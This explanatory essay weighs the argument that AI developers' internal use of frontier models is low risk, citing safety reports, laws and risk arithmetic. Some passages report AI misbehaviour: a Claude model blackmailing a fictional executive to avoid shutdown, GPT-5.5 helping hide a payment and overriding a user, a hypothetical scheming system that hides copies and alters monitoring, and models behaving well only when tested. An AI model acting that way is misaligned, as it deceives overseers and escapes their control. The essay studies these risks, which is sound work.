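# The trusted-insider argument that internal AI use is low risk

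## What internal AI use is and which risks it carries

The trusted-insider argument holds that AI companies run little risk when they use their own newest models in-house, because the people who use them are few, vetted, expert and accountable. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually use a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) internally for weeks or months before anyone outside can buy access to it. Some models are never released to the public. Internal use carries two risks that need to be assessed separately: the users may misuse the model, and the model may act badly no matter who is using it.

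### What internal use covers

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes publicly released models when staff run them with extra capabilities, broader access or weaker safety filters. The wider definition is more useful because a company can keep using a version with weaker safety filters long after it has released the ordinary one.

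Coding is the most visible use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code, according to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Staff also use models to design and analyse experiments, review code, prepare training data and look for security flaws, and they test each new model by working with it. They now do much of this through agents, which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks on computer systems. An agent opens files, runs commands and chooses each next step based on the results, while a person checks in occasionally or not at all.

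Companies keep models internal for varying lengths of time before release, and outsiders often cannot tell how long. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before launching it in 2023. The public figure for GPT-5, launched in 2025, is three weeks, but that is how long an outside evaluator had access, and OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. Safe Superintelligence's only planned product is a superintelligent system, so the company may never release the models it builds along the way.

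### How it differs from public release

An internal model is usually newer and more capable than any model on sale, and it may have fewer safeguards. Before release, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Internally, researchers often work with a helpful-only model, a version that complies with any request because it lacks the usual refusal training. They have decent reasons to do so. Anthropic, for instance, used a helpful-only version of one model in a virology trial because refusals would have hidden how much the model could contribute. Safeguards also often reduce capability somewhat, and Stix and colleagues expect that to create pressure to use weaker safeguards internally.

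Internal use differs from customer use in access as much as in safeguards. Paying customers reach a model through an interface that limits and logs what they do. An internal system may read the company's private code, write to parts of it, start training runs and use other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite the system's standing instructions. The system may also work close to the model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the involvement of the company that made it.

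Internal use is also harder for outsiders to monitor. Once a model is on the market, customers complain about it, academics test it and journalists write about it. Without these sources, public knowledge of an internal model depends on what the company chooses or is legally required to disclose. Accounts of internal use therefore involve a good deal of inference. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no public evidence showed which permissions internal systems had.

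### The example of Claude Mythos Preview

The internal release of Claude Mythos Preview is documented more fully. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff could previously use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. In early 2026, while Mythos Preview was still in training, early signs of its ability worried the company enough that it held the model back from agent work for 24 hours and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), in security and in the study of models' inner workings ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights, and replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to see how it would handle them. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the block.

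Wide internal use of Mythos Preview began on 24 February 2026. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it gave access only to a limited set of partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. It restricted access because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability that could also speed up attacks. Anthropic's employees and some outside pilot users had therefore spent six weeks working with versions of a model that the company decided not to offer to the general public.

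The 24-hour review did not settle whether the model was safe. Anthropic later found that it had put too little pressure on the model in long agent sessions, and that the most worrying behaviour, taking actions nobody had requested, came to light only through monitoring of internal use. A few people testing for one day could not reproduce the variety of work a whole company would give the model. Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and said it would repeat it.

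### Two sources of risk

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's systems, including employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Model misbehaviour means that a model takes harmful action that no user or developer asked for.

In a guide for companies that must report on internal risks, Delaney and colleagues base their framework on this division between insiders and the model itself. They judge each source of risk by three factors: means (the ability to cause harm), motive (a reason or tendency to do so) and opportunity (the chance to succeed despite safeguards). Harm requires all three at once, so a company can argue for safety by showing convincingly that one is missing. They still recommend giving evidence on all three, in case one argument fails.

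| Source of risk | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | How much does the internal model add to what a person could already do with public models? | What do background checks, past security violations and warning signs reveal about staff? | How many people hold each kind of access, and would logs or approval rules stop them? |
| The model | Can it carry out a harmful task and hide what it is doing? | Does it act against its developer when it appears to be unobserved? | Which systems can it reach, and how often do monitors catch bad behaviour? |

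Either source can lead to any of three outcomes: sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse, or theft of the model's weights. In sabotage, a person or a model could poison the data that trains the next generation of models or corrupt the tests meant to check it, and the damage could build up unnoticed over successive models. Catastrophic misuse means things like biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and the guide uses the term even where a model acts alone. Unlike the other two, theft of the weights takes the model out of the developer's control, so the thief can train away any remaining safety measures and run the model without monitoring.

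The trusted-insider argument falls almost entirely in the top row of this grid. Vetting, meaning checks on a person before and during employment, bears on motive. The small number of users and their accountability bear on opportunity. Expertise is harder to place, since an expert may need less help from a model but can also do more with it. All four describe the users rather than the model, so they can reduce model misbehaviour only by limiting its opportunity, if skilled and accountable users notice what an agent is doing and stop it in time.

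The argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm weakens as models become more capable. The argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on how well the controls withstood the latest serious attempt to break them. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, though motive is also hard to measure. Models sometimes behave well because they are being evaluated, and foreign agents are difficult to catch even with excellent personnel security.

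By their standard of safety, a company need only show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI already creates. This standard is sensible, and it means that the added risk changes over time. The extra help that an insider gets from an internal model, known as uplift, should be greatest just after a jump in capability and shrink as public models catch up. Trust in insiders therefore matters most in the weeks before release.

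The framework covers only intentional or goal-directed harm, so it excludes faulty code that a model writes because the task was too hard for it. It includes outside attackers only when they work with an insider, on the grounds that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a released one. As a result, it gives little coverage to honest employees who make mistakes or whose accounts an outsider has taken over. These employees are insiders in the ordinary sense because they have authorised access, and an assessment of internal use has to include them.

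### What the law requires

The law with the most direct force today is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from internal use such as a model getting round the company's oversight. The plan must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

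The law sets high thresholds. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so an employee who copied and sold a frontier model would not trigger a report by that act alone. Delaney and colleagues point out that the law requires companies to describe their practices in the plan and follow them, but sets no minimum standard for those practices.

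Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must register with the state by then, and the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The duties on internal use match California's almost word for word. The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), require companies to report incidents within 72 hours and to get the regulator's agreement if they want a different schedule for their risk summaries. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise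 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the European Union, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Kwon and Casper think that these obligations mostly extend to models that never leave the company, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but the boundaries remain untested. The accompanying Code of Practice explicitly counts the developer's own use as use, and calls for protection against insider threats, including models that copy out their own weights. The Code binds only the companies that sign it.

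Kwon and Casper found three gaps that could let internal systems escape these rules. One gap is in scope, because neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so there is no fixed point at which a company's experiments with a model become use that requires a review. The final New York text, which came after their paper, still doesn't define the term.

Another gap is that the rules suit products released in distinct versions, while internal systems change continually. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then adjusts it daily through February with further training and new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it does not have to disclose any of them before the next quarterly summary.

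The most important gap for the trusted-insider argument is in what regulators know. Regulators in both states receive summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently check them. Under the EU Code, companies must submit detailed model reports when they place a model on the market, so for a purely internal model officials see mainly a high-level account of the company's procedures. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

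The internal-use provisions of the California and New York laws do not require a company to state how many people can use an unreleased model or how it vets them. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report both, with separate counts for each access tier (a group of staff with the same level of permission) and for helpful-only models. They recommend sending this information to regulators in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of the defences would also help a malicious insider get past them.

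## The case that trusted users keep internal use low risk

No AI developer is known to have set out the trusted-insider argument in full, but parts of it appear in risk reports, in rules on who may use an unfiltered model, and in what company safety frameworks leave out. The reconstruction below is the strongest case those parts allow. The argument is about misuse, and it concludes that a company that gives a new model only to its own people should expect very little deliberate harm from them, and far less than if it sold the same model to the public.

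### The four premises

Internal models have few users. A company cannot know what millions of customers intend, but it employs a limited number of people and can restrict a given model to some of them, which leaves fewer people who might misuse it. A short list of users also makes the other checks practical, since a manager can properly review fifty access requests but not fifty thousand.

Employees who use AI internally are vetted, whereas a stranger can open a customer account with little more than an email address and a payment card. Employees have given a real name and a work history, and they work beside colleagues who may notice a change in them. Vetting keeps out some people who would misuse a model and discourages others from applying. Delaney and colleagues accept thorough vetting, few flagged staff and strong deterrence as evidence that insiders lack a motive to cause harm.

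Trusted users are experts who know how models usually behave, so they make fewer mistakes with them and recognise odd outputs sooner. This premise mostly concerns error and strange model behaviour. Expertise helps against malice only through colleagues, who may notice that someone's training run makes no sense for the project it supposedly serves.

Staff are accountable for how they use a model. They work under their own names on company systems that can record their requests, and they can lose their jobs or go to prison if those records show a crime. Some of the worst misuse is also slow, which leaves time to detect it. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Anthropic had outside attackers in mind, but the reasoning also applies to employees, because each logged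 query gives someone a chance to notice. It applies less well to an employee who is already a biologist and needs less help.

### The argument as a formula

The premises fit into one product:

Expected misuse harm per year = N × p × s × h

N is the number of people with access, p is the chance that any one of them attempts misuse in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm a successful attempt does, in lives, dollars or any other unit. Because p, s and h are averages, multiplying them is accurate only if they are unrelated. If the people with the deepest access are also the ones foreign spies approach, the product understates the risk, and the company should calculate p × s × h for each person and add the results.

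| Premise | Terms it lowers | How |
|---|---|---|
| Few | N | Fewer people could attempt misuse |
| Vetted | p | Checks remove or discourage some people who would attempt it |
| Expert | s, a little | Colleagues may recognise suspicious work, though a skilled wrongdoer is also more likely to succeed |
| Accountable | p, s and sometimes h | Fear of punishment deters, monitoring can interrupt an attempt, and early discovery can limit the damage |

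Some invented numbers show why the argument is attractive. Suppose a public model has 10 million users, one in 10,000 of them attempts serious misuse each year, and filters stop all but one in 1,000 attempts. That gives one successful misuse a year. Now suppose 1,000 employees use a stronger, unfiltered model, one in 100,000 of them attempts misuse each year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. That gives one successful misuse every thousand years. Internal use is then a thousand times safer, even though each attempt is a hundred times more likely to succeed, unless each internal success does far more damage.

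By the same arithmetic, a tenfold error in each of N, p and s would wipe out the whole advantage. The premises also do little to lower h, which depends mainly on how capable the model is and how much its user can access. Internal models tend to be more capable, and their users tend to have more access.

This formula does not cover model misbehaviour, because p is the chance that a person decides to do harm. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by the blogger thezvi on the company's August 2026 assessment, describes the formula Anthropic uses for that risk. It multiplies the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs by the expected harm if it does, and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Neither headcount nor human intent is a term in it, so a company could reduce p to zero without changing the model's own tendencies.

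### Why the terms might be small

Public release gives model access to people whom an AI company would not hire. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on activity disrupted over about eight months, describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. They used Claude for cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance of dissidents, among other things. Almost all of them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the more capable Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's outputs to train another.

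That record supports the comparison with public release. It is much weaker evidence that employees are harmless, because a team looking for abuse by customers might miss abuse by staff.

There is some evidence that s can stay low even without filters, at least for older models. In a trial that Anthropic described in February, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unfiltered Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored 63% on average, against 25% for a group with only the internet, but every participant made critical errors. An insider with a helpful-only model is in much the same position as the participants who had Claude. This support is weaker now, because by August Anthropic accepted that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon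 filters off*.

Self-interest should keep p low. Staff at a leading AI company are well paid and often own shares that would lose value in a scandal, and most would have to live in the world they had harmed. Someone who wants to hurt many people also has easier ways to do it than passing interviews at an AI company and waiting for access to the right model.

No employee is publicly known to have used an unreleased model to cause deaths or damage on the scale that California's law counts as catastrophic. But frontier companies have existed for only a few years and disclose little about internal use. Their record is enough to rule out frequent disasters, but not to show whether the yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

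### Where developers rely on the argument

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* comes closest to an official version of this argument. One of its main claims is that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". Engineered misalignment means that a person or an AI system deliberately gives a model harmful tendencies, for instance by planting a backdoor that makes it misbehave on a hidden signal. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, paraphrases the company's reasoning as two claims, that planting a capable backdoor without being caught is hard and that few people would want a catastrophe, because people act in their own interest. On this reasoning, s and p in the formula are both low.

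The claim covers anyone who might corrupt a model, including outsiders, and concerns sabotage rather than using a finished model to build a weapon. It is therefore only part of the trusted-insider argument. The LessWrong post calls the reasoning unsatisfying, and thezvi objects that someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended.

Anthropic relies on the vetting premise more openly with certain customers. Its filters block help with chemical and biological weapons, but it exempts some users after checking them by hand. As of February, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic was also willing to serve unfiltered models on government networks to any number of appropriately authorised people with US Secret or Top Secret clearance, and it noted that millions hold such clearances.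 N could be very large here, so the argument depends on low p and controlled access. The company judged abuse of an exemption "overall unlikely, though not implausible", citing its vetting, its monitoring of trusted customers and its searches for leaked access keys. It expected to grant more exemptions over time.

The timing of OpenAI's safeguards implies that it trusts its staff. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a December comparison by an organisation that evaluates frontier models, quotes OpenAI's rules for two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches the "High" level needs security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs those safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. If "deploy" means release to customers, staff could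 use a High model before the safeguards required for customers are ready. That order makes sense if the main danger from staff is that they let the weights leak, and if they can otherwise be trusted with the model.

OpenAI, however, does not assume that insiders are harmless. Delaney and colleagues quote its April 2025 Preparedness Framework as saying that safeguards "need to be robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework addresses internal use most directly where a model might undermine human control. This focus on the model rather than its users is compatible with trusting staff but is hardly an argument for doing so.

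The biological threat scenarios that METR quotes from Meta's framework involve small cells with limited skills and well-resourced groups of experts, and don't mention employees. xAI names malicious use and loss of control as its two major categories of risk, and an employee could fall under malicious use as easily as a customer could. All twelve published policies include safeguards that METR describes as meant to prevent "unauthorized use" of dangerous capabilities. An employee with a company login is an authorised user, so policies built around preventing unauthorised use can fail to address insiders even if nobody has decided that insiders are safe.

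### What developers concede

The plainest concession is Anthropic's judgment in February that its security would make stealing the weights difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". Anthropic put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, the security standard it applies to its most capable models, because defending against them would take more investment than it had yet made. Delaney and colleagues give insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service as an example.

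For such people s is not reliably low, so the company depends on p being low. It has to hope that it employs none of them, or that those it employs never try. The standard was still ASL-3 in August, according to thezvi. By then Anthropic had an internal-only system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its next most capable model, so a thief had more to gain than in February.

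Anthropic's August assessment also acknowledged gaps in accountability, since automated review of logged model use "still doesn't cover all employees" or all activity near its most sensitive resources. The company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls are meant to prevent honest mistakes, and it is harder to stop someone who is determined to get around them.

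Anthropic's most awkward admission is that outside workers, whom it had hardly thought of as insiders, used Claude without the biological-weapons filters. The Next Web, citing the August document, reported that roughly 50,000 people working through vendors had about 133 million such exchanges from May 2025 to April 2026. They were giving feedback that Anthropic uses to improve its models. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the recording of suspicious traffic for these workers, whom Anthropic had not vetted. Many of the vendors' checks would not have stopped even less capable attackers, and Anthropic thought that someone planning misuse could probably have got a job testing its models for weaknesses. Its February assessment had entirely overlooked the platforms these workers used. The company has since raised its estimate of the biological and chemical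 risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

Those eleven months nevertheless provide some of the best evidence that p is small. Anthropic had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

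If all 50,000 people had access for the whole period and none attempted misuse, the true rate is probably below one attempt per 15,000 people per year (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a company with 1,000 users would expect one attempt in about 15 years, and one with 50,000 would expect more than three every year. The real upper limit is higher, because many contractors presumably stayed for less than eleven months, those who assumed the filters were on had less reason to try, and the search could have missed a carefully disguised request. Rigorous vetting does not explain the low rate.

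The Next Web mentioned no similar reading of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Most were probably legitimate research, since testing dangerous capabilities is part of those teams' work. But if nobody read them, the reviewers assumed that employees were acting in good faith, so the review can't be used as evidence that they were.

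## The case that trust in users is not enough

Critics of the trusted-insider argument raise two objections. Some agree that users' intentions matter but doubt that insiders can be relied on, because some betray their employer, make mistakes or lose control of their accounts. Better vetting and tighter access would partly address this objection. Other critics think user intent is the wrong thing to measure, because a model can cause harm that no user wanted, even if every employee is loyal.

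### Insiders who fail

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, warns that employees may misuse a model "for ideological or practical reasons". It adds that the public probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful AI. This second objection holds even if every employee is loyal. A company vets people for loyalty to the company, so someone who does exactly what the chief executive orders will pass, whatever the orders are.

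Stix and colleagues list several things a rogue employee could do. The worst is to sabotage training by planting a backdoor that carries over from one generation to the next, which could leave a line of models loyal to one person even after that person loses access. A cruder method is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. In early 2025, according to press reports that an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed, Grok 3's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok 3 was a public model, but nobody outside a company sees the system prompt of an internal one.

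Restricting a model to a company's leaders also leaves few colleagues in a position to notice misuse, so a lower N in the formula may come with a higher s. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the next model, who drift from company business into pursuing power for themselves. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk, but a group with a capable enough AI system could do without most of them. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that limiting access protects the public only if the people who have it are trustworthy.

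Most insiders who cause harm don't intend to. According to *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and security, most insider incidents come from a combination of access, convenience and weak oversight. Background checks do little about any of these. They also do little about account takeover, where an outsider may be using a well-meaning employee's account.

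Defenders can reply that few people betray their employers in any given year, and that Anthropic's review of its contractors' unfiltered conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. This objection then becomes a dispute about how often trusted users misuse their access, which better data could settle.

### Why little misuse does not mean little risk

The objection about user intent is easiest to see as a sum:

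Expected harm per year = deliberate misuse + honest error + account takeover + model misbehaviour

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | What trust in users does |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | A user decides to cause harm | Lowers it directly, through vetting and deterrence |
| Honest error | A well-meaning user makes a mistake | Lowers it if the users are skilled; good character alone does little |
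| Account takeover | An outsider acts through a user's account or device | Lowers it a little, if alert users recognise attempts to trick them |
| Model misbehaviour | A model takes harmful action that nobody asked for | Lowers it only if users prevent the action or catch it in time |

None of the four amounts can be negative, so the total is at least as large as the largest of them. A company that knows misuse is tiny still knows almost nothing about how large the total could be.

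The invented company from earlier has one successful misuse every thousand years. If the harm from each counts as 1, deliberate misuse contributes 0.001 a year. If honest error contributes 0.01, account takeover 0.005 and model misbehaviour 0.05, the total is 0.066, and removing every malicious employee would cut it by less than 2%. But if the other three contribute only 0.0001 each, the total is 0.0013, misuse makes up most of the risk, and the trusted-insider argument's conclusion is correct. Anyone who calls internal use safe therefore needs evidence about all four sources of harm, although the sum doesn't show that internal use is dangerous.

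A defender of the argument can accept this and still hold that trusted staff will not misuse the model. But that does not show that internal use is low risk.

Google DeepMind uses a similar division in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), sorting risks by their cause. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated, and structural risks come from incentives and culture, with no single agent at fault. These categories match the sum above only loosely. DeepMind's "mistakes" are the AI's own, which count here as model misbehaviour, and the sum leaves out structural risks, so it may understate the total. DeepMind expects severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works better when nobody is trying to defeat it. If that is right, the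 biggest threat to the trusted-insider conclusion is a model that works against its developer, rather than one that makes mistakes.

The four amounts also affect one another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that techniques for making an AI system do what people want can also make it easier for its users and designers to misuse. A perfectly obedient model would never misbehave in the sense used here, but it would do anything a malicious employee asked. Trust in users therefore matters most when the model reliably obeys them.

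*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "harmful compliance" with a bad request and a model acting against its user. Both occurred in one of the paper's simulations, in which GPT-5.5 worked for the founder of a fictional company. In one run it helped the founder hide a payment from investors, and in another it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. A company that trained a model to avoid only one of these failures might make the other more common.

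### What a careful user can prevent

The best reply in favour of trusted users is that they restrain the model as well as themselves. They write clear instructions, limit an agent's access and stop it when something looks wrong. How much this helps depends mainly on how much of the agent's work they read. Suppose a user reads a share r of an agent's actions before they take effect, and recognises a harmful one with probability d. If harmful actions are as likely to be read as any others, the share of them that gets through is 1 − r × d. A user who reads everything and recognises 90% of harmful actions lets 10% through. An equally skilled user who reads one action in twenty lets 95.5% through. Perfect judgment would reduce that only to 95%, so hiring better experts makes almost no difference when they read so little.

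Internal agents lower r. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a September paper on placing outside assessors within AI companies, says that developers often let internal models work with high autonomy. Kwon and Casper describe arrangements in which one system decides which others to call, or several work together with minimal human oversight. Stix and colleagues count AI systems as a separate group of users, possibly the only one for some models. If a model's only users are AI systems, the "few, vetted, expert and accountable" people on whom the trusted-insider argument relies are not watching its work.

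Clear instructions also have limits. Stix and colleagues give two main ways a model can end up with goals its developers did not intend. Training may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, or the model may learn the right behaviour in training but fail to apply it in new situations. Both happen before the user gives any instructions. Good instructions can help a user avoid a fault they know about, but many faults are discovered only in use, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview.

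Users may also depend on an agent's own account of its work. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) makes this point about intelligence agencies with the case of Kim Philby, the British officer who headed MI6's anti-Soviet section while spying for Moscow. Philby stole secrets, but he also worked where MI6 turned information into assessments, and could see which doubts his colleagues were beginning to have. An AI agent that selects, ranks and summarises reports holds a similar position, even without a motive, because it determines what an analyst sees before the analyst starts to think. An engineer who reads an agent's summary of six hours' work depends on the agent in much the same way.

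### The test track and the biology laboratory

Adler (2025), a former OpenAI employee, argues in the post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that companies should monitor internal use "even if they fully trust their employees", at a minimum by logging it all and searching the logs afterwards. Adler compares an AI company to a biology laboratory testing new pathogens, which may get out if the laboratory doesn't control things like air pressure. An AI system might escape by exploiting its role in writing the security code meant to contain it. Adler rejects the comparison to a car maker driving a prototype around its own campus, which may make internal use seem safe because the car can't hit a pedestrian in town, however many faults it has.

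Whether staff can be trusted is a separate question from how the AI system they use behaves. Similarly, a laboratory that vets its scientists still needs controlled ventilation, because a pathogen spreads the same way whoever handles it.

A reader of the post objected that test flights would make a better comparison. Engineers can test the parts of an aeroplane indoors, but eventually the whole machine has to fly, and then it can fall on people. Adler answered that a test flight hadn't seemed to involve enough casualties, and that the laboratory also conveys the danger of an irreversible containment breach. But the reader's comparison captures something Adler's misses, because a pathogen can stay in a sealed cabinet for the whole experiment, whereas an AI company uses its model to do work on real systems. The test track is still a fair comparison for a model that answers questions on an isolated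 computer, but not for an agent with a network connection and permission to change code.

METR had drawn a similar contrast in January. Testing before sale makes sense for cars, children's toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the customer. Society demands strong security for pathogens and nuclear technology long before deployment, and METR wants the same for AI that could automate AI research or help build biological weapons. METR also notes that a company can end the risk from internal use by stopping that use, but thieves can still steal a trained model's weights even if nobody ever runs it again. It asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and Anthropic partly did so a year later in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

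### A model that earns more trust

In the other main scenario in the Apollo primer, the staff do nothing malicious, but their confidence in the system is part of the problem. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that gives an advanced system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, and its impressed developers give it harder work, more computing power and more freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. It gets results by quietly working around rules, and the developers respond by giving it more freedom, so the habit strengthens. Eventually the system is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. By the time anyone notices, it may have hidden copies of itself, altered the monitoring and shaped its successors.

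Faster AI progress makes problems harder for staff to catch. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and suppose that AI systems working as researchers raise the factor to 9. Solving 9ᵗ = 3 gives t = 0.5, so what used to be a year's progress would take six months. Staff would then have half as long to understand each system before a better one replaced it.

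The scenario requires every one of its steps to happen, and describing it doesn't show how likely they are. A company might stop it early by reviewing the system's work closely or refusing to widen its access after each success. But expert users could easily make things worse, because they are best placed to appreciate how good the results are.

### The model as an insider

Several writers propose that organisations should treat the model itself as an insider. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer do so in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, and observe that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They say the standard protections also apply to AI: checks before granting trust, monitoring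 afterwards, and the governance that supports both.

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June 2026 memo addressed mainly to the US government, does not treat betrayal as necessary for insider risk. American rules require only authorised access and an action that does damage, "wittingly or unwittingly". A model on a classified network can meet both conditions. But most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes built to catch human insiders may not cover models. Apollo Research recommends adversarial tests before deployment, continuous monitoring, and predefined grounds for withdrawing a model's access. It concedes that models that misbehave in artificial tests won't necessarily do so in real use.

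Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, takes up the same idea in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, a post from October. Nadella argues that a model need not be malicious to be an insider risk, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Nadella wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model, following a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Models can check one another, but Nadella warns that using one opaque model to watch another gives only "nested black boxes", and wants a system that lets people "trust the model the least". The post is written for organisations that deploy AI generally, but its advice applies at least as well to a developer running a model that nobody else has tested.

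If the model is an insider, the four premises have to hold for it as well as for the staff. It may well be expert, but it is hardly one of a few, since a company can run thousands of copies. Testing replaces vetting, but a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Accountability fits worst, because a model has no career or liberty to lose. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Graves recounts, Claude faced shutdown, roughly the equivalent of dismissal, and responded by blackmailing the fictional executive who had ordered it. Anthropic has since reported a blackmail rate near zero for a later model.

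### Where the analogy fails

Apollo Research's claim that the two kinds of insider risk are "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. The damage may look the same, but the causes and remedies differ. As Graves notes, models do not betray anyone because of money, ideology, coercion or ego. Checks on debts and foreign contacts therefore have no obvious equivalent for models.

Investigators who study hostile groups see a similar problem. *Signals in the Noise*, a June 2026 paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, quotes one practitioner who called the analogy with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful". Human attackers have budgets, legal worries and colleagues that help an analyst guess their next move, and a rogue agent has none of these. Another interviewee thought the analogy still had value if analysts state which assumptions they are borrowing. That seems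 the better position, because the assumptions about access apply to models much better than the assumptions about motive do.

A more serious difference between employees and AI agents is the share that could be insider threats. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), from Google DeepMind, puts that share at under 0.1% for human employees but allows that it could be close to 100% for a company's internal agents. Copies of one model share its flaws. Suppose a company requires two approvals for a sensitive change. If each human approver has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being corrupt, both will be corrupt one time in a million. But two copies of the same flawed model might approve the same bad change every time. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, adds that agents combine an insider's broad access with an outsider's scale, which could overwhelm protections that rely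 on human labour.

Some of the differences make models easier to guard against than employees. A company can pause a model, copy it, test it thousands of times and partly translate its internal activity into words, none of which it can do to an employee. Graves concludes that an institution that could inspect a trusted system but chose not to would find it hard to justify that choice. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* argues that companies can easily apply many of their defences against spies to scheming models, and that people understand the spy problem much better than the scheming problem.

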